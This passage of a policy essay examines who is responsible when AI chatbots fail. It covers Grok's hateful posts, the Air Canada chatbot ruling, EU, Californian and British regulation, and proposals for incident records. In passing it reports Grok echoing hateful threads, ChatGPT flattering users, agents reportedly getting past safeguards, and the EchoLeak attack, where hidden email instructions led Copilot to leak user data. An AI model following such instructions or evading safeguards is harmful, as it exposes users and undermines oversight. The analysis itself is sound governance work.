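Ezell and colleagues sort causes into three groups, which suit questions of responsibility better than the distinction between weights and configuration does. "System factors" are the things a company builds, including the training data, the learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its inputs and tools). "Contextual factors" are the task, the tools and the information the model encounters in use. "Cognitive errors" are visible mistakes, such as overlooking an important input. Ezell and colleagues classify both the training that made ChatGPT flatter users and the May edit to Grok's prompt as system factors.

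On this view, xAI is responsible whether the fault lies in the weights or the prompt, because it made both. The more important distinction is between text xAI wrote and text it let strangers write. In July, xAI had written the three retired lines, and users had written the hateful threads. But xAI shares the blame for the threads' effect on the bot, since it had told the bot to match the tone of whatever it read.

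### A customer who believed a chatbot

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake went against a company that had denied responsibility for what its chatbot said. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. It replied that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after the trip, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

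Moffatt took the airline to the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and he rejected it. He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada also pointed out that the chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy. Rivers saw no reason a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. In February 2024 he ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

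The decision would have been the same whether the chatbot's error came from an outdated script, a bad prompt or a badly trained model. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked, and Rivers found without it that the company had failed to take reasonable care. Moffatt's conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT, so the chatbot may not have been a language model.

Other courts don't have to follow the ruling, because it came from a small-claims tribunal. Moffatt had also lost money by relying on a specific promise, so a person whom Grok insults would need a different legal claim. But regulators reason similarly about newer systems. The ICO, Britain's data protection authority, confirmed in October 2026 that it had questioned OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about AI agents that reportedly got past safeguards during testing. Its director of technology regulation, Richard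 Nevinson, said that "the fact AI agents act with autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance."

### Laws about models and laws about catastrophes

The EU's AI Act distinguishes a general-purpose model from an AI system, which is a model together with what makes it usable, such as an interface. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply on August 2, 2025, less than four weeks after Grok praised Hitler.

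Editing a system prompt doesn't in itself trigger a report, and it doesn't turn a business customer into a model developer. Under European Commission guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider only if the change uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and a prompt edit requires no training.

An edit could still matter because of its results. The Act defines a serious incident by the harm that an AI system's malfunction causes, including death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. A company therefore couldn't avoid the definition by showing that its weights were sound. It is doubtful that praise for Hitler would meet the definition. Only the part about fundamental rights could plausibly cover such posts,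 and the company's lawyers would argue that offensive speech does not necessarily breach those rules.

The third draft of the EU's code of practice, as quoted by Ezell and colleagues, required signatories who had to report an incident to describe the chain of events and provide a "root cause analysis," including the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that produced them. Ezell and colleagues objected in August 2025 that the EU had not explained how to do this analysis or what information to use. A company could satisfy such a vague requirement with the sort of account that xAI had already published.

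California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The definition covers deaths and injuries from a loss of control over a model, harm from catastrophic risks, and models that deceive their developers in ways that make catastrophe more likely, but does not cover offensive replies.

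California's law is one of the few in which the difference between weights and configuration matters. Its definition of a reportable incident includes unauthorized modification of a model's weights if it results in death or injury. xAI's "unauthorized modification" of May 2025 changed a prompt, and nobody reported a physical injury, so it would meet neither condition. The definition is sensibly narrow because the legislature wanted reports of theft, sabotage and disasters, not of every offensive reply. But it leaves an employee's secret change to the prompt of a chatbot with millions of readers outside the reporting system.

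### What officials did after July 2025

Officials in several countries reacted to Grok's posts within days. A Turkish court ordered a block on replies that insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, and prosecutors opened an investigation. Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said he would report Grok to the European Commission over abusive replies about Polish politicians, including Prime Minister Donald Tusk. The Commission said it was in contact with the company. In the United States, House members from both parties wrote to Musk.

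Turkey and Poland acted on July 9, before xAI published its explanation, so the technical cause could not have influenced them. The affair also did not stop other officials from buying Grok. On July 14 the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies, including xAI.

### The sexualized images

A later scandal led to formal cases. On December 31, 2025, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and users began asking the bot to undress real people in photos. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites an estimate that Grok published at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days, or about 140 a minute. By one count, about 23,000 of the images depicted children. X restricted the feature on January 8.

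On January 26, 2026, the Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. According to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026), the Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform, and whether it sent the Commission a special risk report before introducing functions with "a critical impact on X's risk profile."

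An image tool is clearly a new function. The lines that xAI blamed for the July posts are harder to call one, even though they affected users immediately. If only new functions require a fresh assessment, a company can drastically change a bot's behavior by editing its prompt, with no new assessment required. The general duty to reduce risks would still apply, but a regulator would have to enforce it after the damage was done.

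According to El Español's *Bruselas lanza otro expediente sancionador contra X por las imágenes sexualizadas* (2026), the Commission considered X's first fixes insufficient, and a spokesperson said X had to eliminate sexualized images, not just limit them. X risks a fine of up to 6% of its turnover. This case is separate from the €120 million fine of December 2025, which concerned paid verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data. Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted X's remedies for those breaches in July 2026.

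The image case was still unresolved in early December 2026, when Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, criticized how X had assessed its own risks. None of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item." X could defend the omission only if Grok were somebody else's service. Vergnolle found that Grok comes in three variants and argues that it is either part of X or a related system, so X should have assessed it. The article is an opinion piece and the full study is not yet published, but the omission is easy to check in X's reports.

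Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened its own case on January 12. As of the October 14 update to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the case was still open and Ofcom had not yet issued provisional findings. It had narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content, setting aside the duties to protect children from pornography after X closed a gap that let unverified accounts see some age-restricted material. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in serious cases a court can order internet providers to block a site.

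Ofcom has examined how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report it and how moderators handled the reports. None of these questions depends on whether the fault lay in the weights or the configuration. SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026) notes that the regulator would also consider whether X had updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to its service. Technical history could matter there, because answering that question requires knowing what changed and when.

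Where the chatbot appears matters much more in British law. Ofcom can investigate images that Grok posts on X, but it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service, because the Online Safety Act doesn't fully cover chatbots. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that coverage depends on whether a service lets users interact with each other, offers search or produces pornography. A company could therefore bring a chatbot under the Act or remove it from coverage by changing its features, without changing its weights.

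Ofcom got changes to standalone Grok without a formal case. SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, stopped people from generating or viewing images of real people in revealing clothes, and later blocked pornographic images for users with UK internet addresses. A block that depends on the user's address is a configuration change, so the model may still be able to produce the images for people elsewhere. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* cites an earlier Reuters finding that Grok was still generating sexualized pictures when users said outright that the subjects had not consented.

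Lawmakers responded to the scandal with a rule about the product. In December 2026 an EU ban took effect on AI tools that create sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent. Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* reports that the Commission had asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were protecting users. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had not yet enforced the DSA. One clear advantage of banning outcomes is that a company cannot escape the ban by shifting the blame from one part of its system to another.

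All these procedures are slow. In May 2026 X promised Ofcom that it would review users' reports of suspected hate and terror content within 24 hours on average. That is an improvement for ordinary posts, but Grok's July 2025 episode lasted only 16 hours from the faulty update to the shutdown. A platform could keep this promise and still leave most of a bot's offending posts up until the bot had stopped.

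### Why companies prefer this explanation

If courts and regulators mostly ignore the technical cause, companies must have other reasons for emphasizing it. A configuration fault is quick to fix, so the company can announce the repair along with the problem. Blaming the configuration also protects the reputation of the model, which the company sells to other businesses and may have spent months training. xAI launched Grok 4 the day after its bot praised Hitler, and blaming a few old instructions made that launch easier to defend.

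Only the company has the logs, so outsiders can seldom contradict its explanation. Suppose an outsider initially thinks a fault is equally likely to come from the weights or the configuration. Suppose also, using invented rates, that a company blames its configuration 90% of the time when the configuration is at fault and 50% of the time when the weights are, and otherwise blames its training. When the company blames its configuration, the outsider should raise the probability of that cause from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or 64%. When it blames its training, the probability that the weights are at fault rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or 83%, because companies seldom give that answer when it is false. Before anyone looked at the details, OpenAI's admission about ChatGPT's flattery therefore deserved more trust than xAI's statement about July.

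Companies may also describe the trigger accurately but leave out the conditions around it. Vergnolle cites reporting based on internal documents that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year. xAI promised round-the-clock monitors in May, and they may have been a separate group, but such a small safety team still helps explain why bad replies continued for hours. A post-mortem about a prompt would not mention the team's size. In Vergnolle's view, the safeguards against sexualized images "were removed, or never built," which makes their absence a management decision rather than a technical cause.

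Post-mortems are still useful, even from a company with an interest in the answer. Anthropic identified the line that made Claude Code worse, the dates it was in use and the models on which it had tested the effect. Anyone with access to those models could add the line to a prompt and measure the drop in quality. OpenAI gave users a command to remove the instruction against goblins. A company that publishes the exact wording takes a risk, because researchers can test it and report that it has no effect. xAI took the same risk when it published its three lines.

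Outsiders can test whether the configuration line a company blames causes the fault, but they can't verify the company's assurance that nothing else changed that week. They also have to be careful not to punish candor. OpenAI drew criticism for what its long post on flattery omitted, while Microsoft's brief posts about Bing gave critics much less detail to examine. If only the companies that explain the most suffer for it, the others will learn to publish a short statement about a configuration error.

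### What an independent investigator would need

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, by Ezell and colleagues, concludes that developers "have poor incentives to share some of their findings externally," and that outsiders can't get the missing information themselves. Public databases of AI incidents rely on news reports and voluntary submissions, which lack activity logs and details of the system. The paper gives the example of a Korean chatbot that insulted minorities. One database lists the cause as "distributional bias," meaning roughly that the model had learned a skewed picture from its data. Only internal records could show whether there was a more specific cause, such as the instructions given to human raters.

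*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) makes the related point that collecting reports doesn't by itself reduce risk, and it describes the analysis of AI incidents as in its infancy. One method it covers uses language models to read incident reports and arrange possible causes in a fault tree, a diagram that works backward from a failure to the events that could have produced it. This can organize the possibilities, but if the only report is the company's own, the tree will start from the company's account of what happened.

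Ezell and colleagues want developers and deployers to give some information in every incident report and to keep the rest for investigators:

- **In the report:** the exact versions of the model and the system, settings such as sampling temperature, links to public documentation, and logs with private details removed.
- **Kept for investigators:** complete inputs and outputs for the model and for each part of the software around it, timestamps, and change logs covering training data, learning methods and code.
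- **In severe cases:** supervised access to the same version of the model, so that an investigator can re-run the incident.

With these records, an investigator could settle several disputes about Grok. The complete inputs from July 7 and 8 would show when the retired lines first appeared and whether the bot had begun to misbehave before then. The change logs would show whether xAI had altered the weights before Musk announced an improved Grok on July 4. With the saved model, the investigator could replay hostile threads with and without the lines, and do the same with the June weights.

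The proposal ties change logs to new versions of the model, but xAI's July update changed the code around a model that may have stayed the same. A log updated only when the weights change would miss most configuration faults. To cover them, it would need an entry for every change to what the model receives.

Records may also be deleted before anyone investigates. Many companies delete conversations for good reasons of privacy and cost. Anthropic's default in 2025 was to keep them for 30 days, or up to two years if they broke its rules. The abusive Bing conversation that a user reported in November 2022 drew no outside attention until the following February. A 30-day rule would have deleted it before the end of December. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default period that companies extend when an incident needs investigation, and longer storage for riskier uses. An extension helps only if someone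 recognizes the incident before the default period ends.

An inquiry can also stay private. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* examines EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal a user's confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but the public notices described only what had happened, not why the model had followed the email's instructions. Outsiders can't tell whether the fix made the model ignore such instructions or only filtered the ones the researchers had used.

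Regulators could demand the missing details, but Ezell and colleagues point out that regulators may lack the technical staff to interpret them and that there is no secure system for sharing such records. Uncertain liability also discourages companies from keeping records. If only a regulator may read the full file, the public still couldn't check the stated cause, so Ezell and colleagues recommend that investigators release part of the data or report regularly on their findings.
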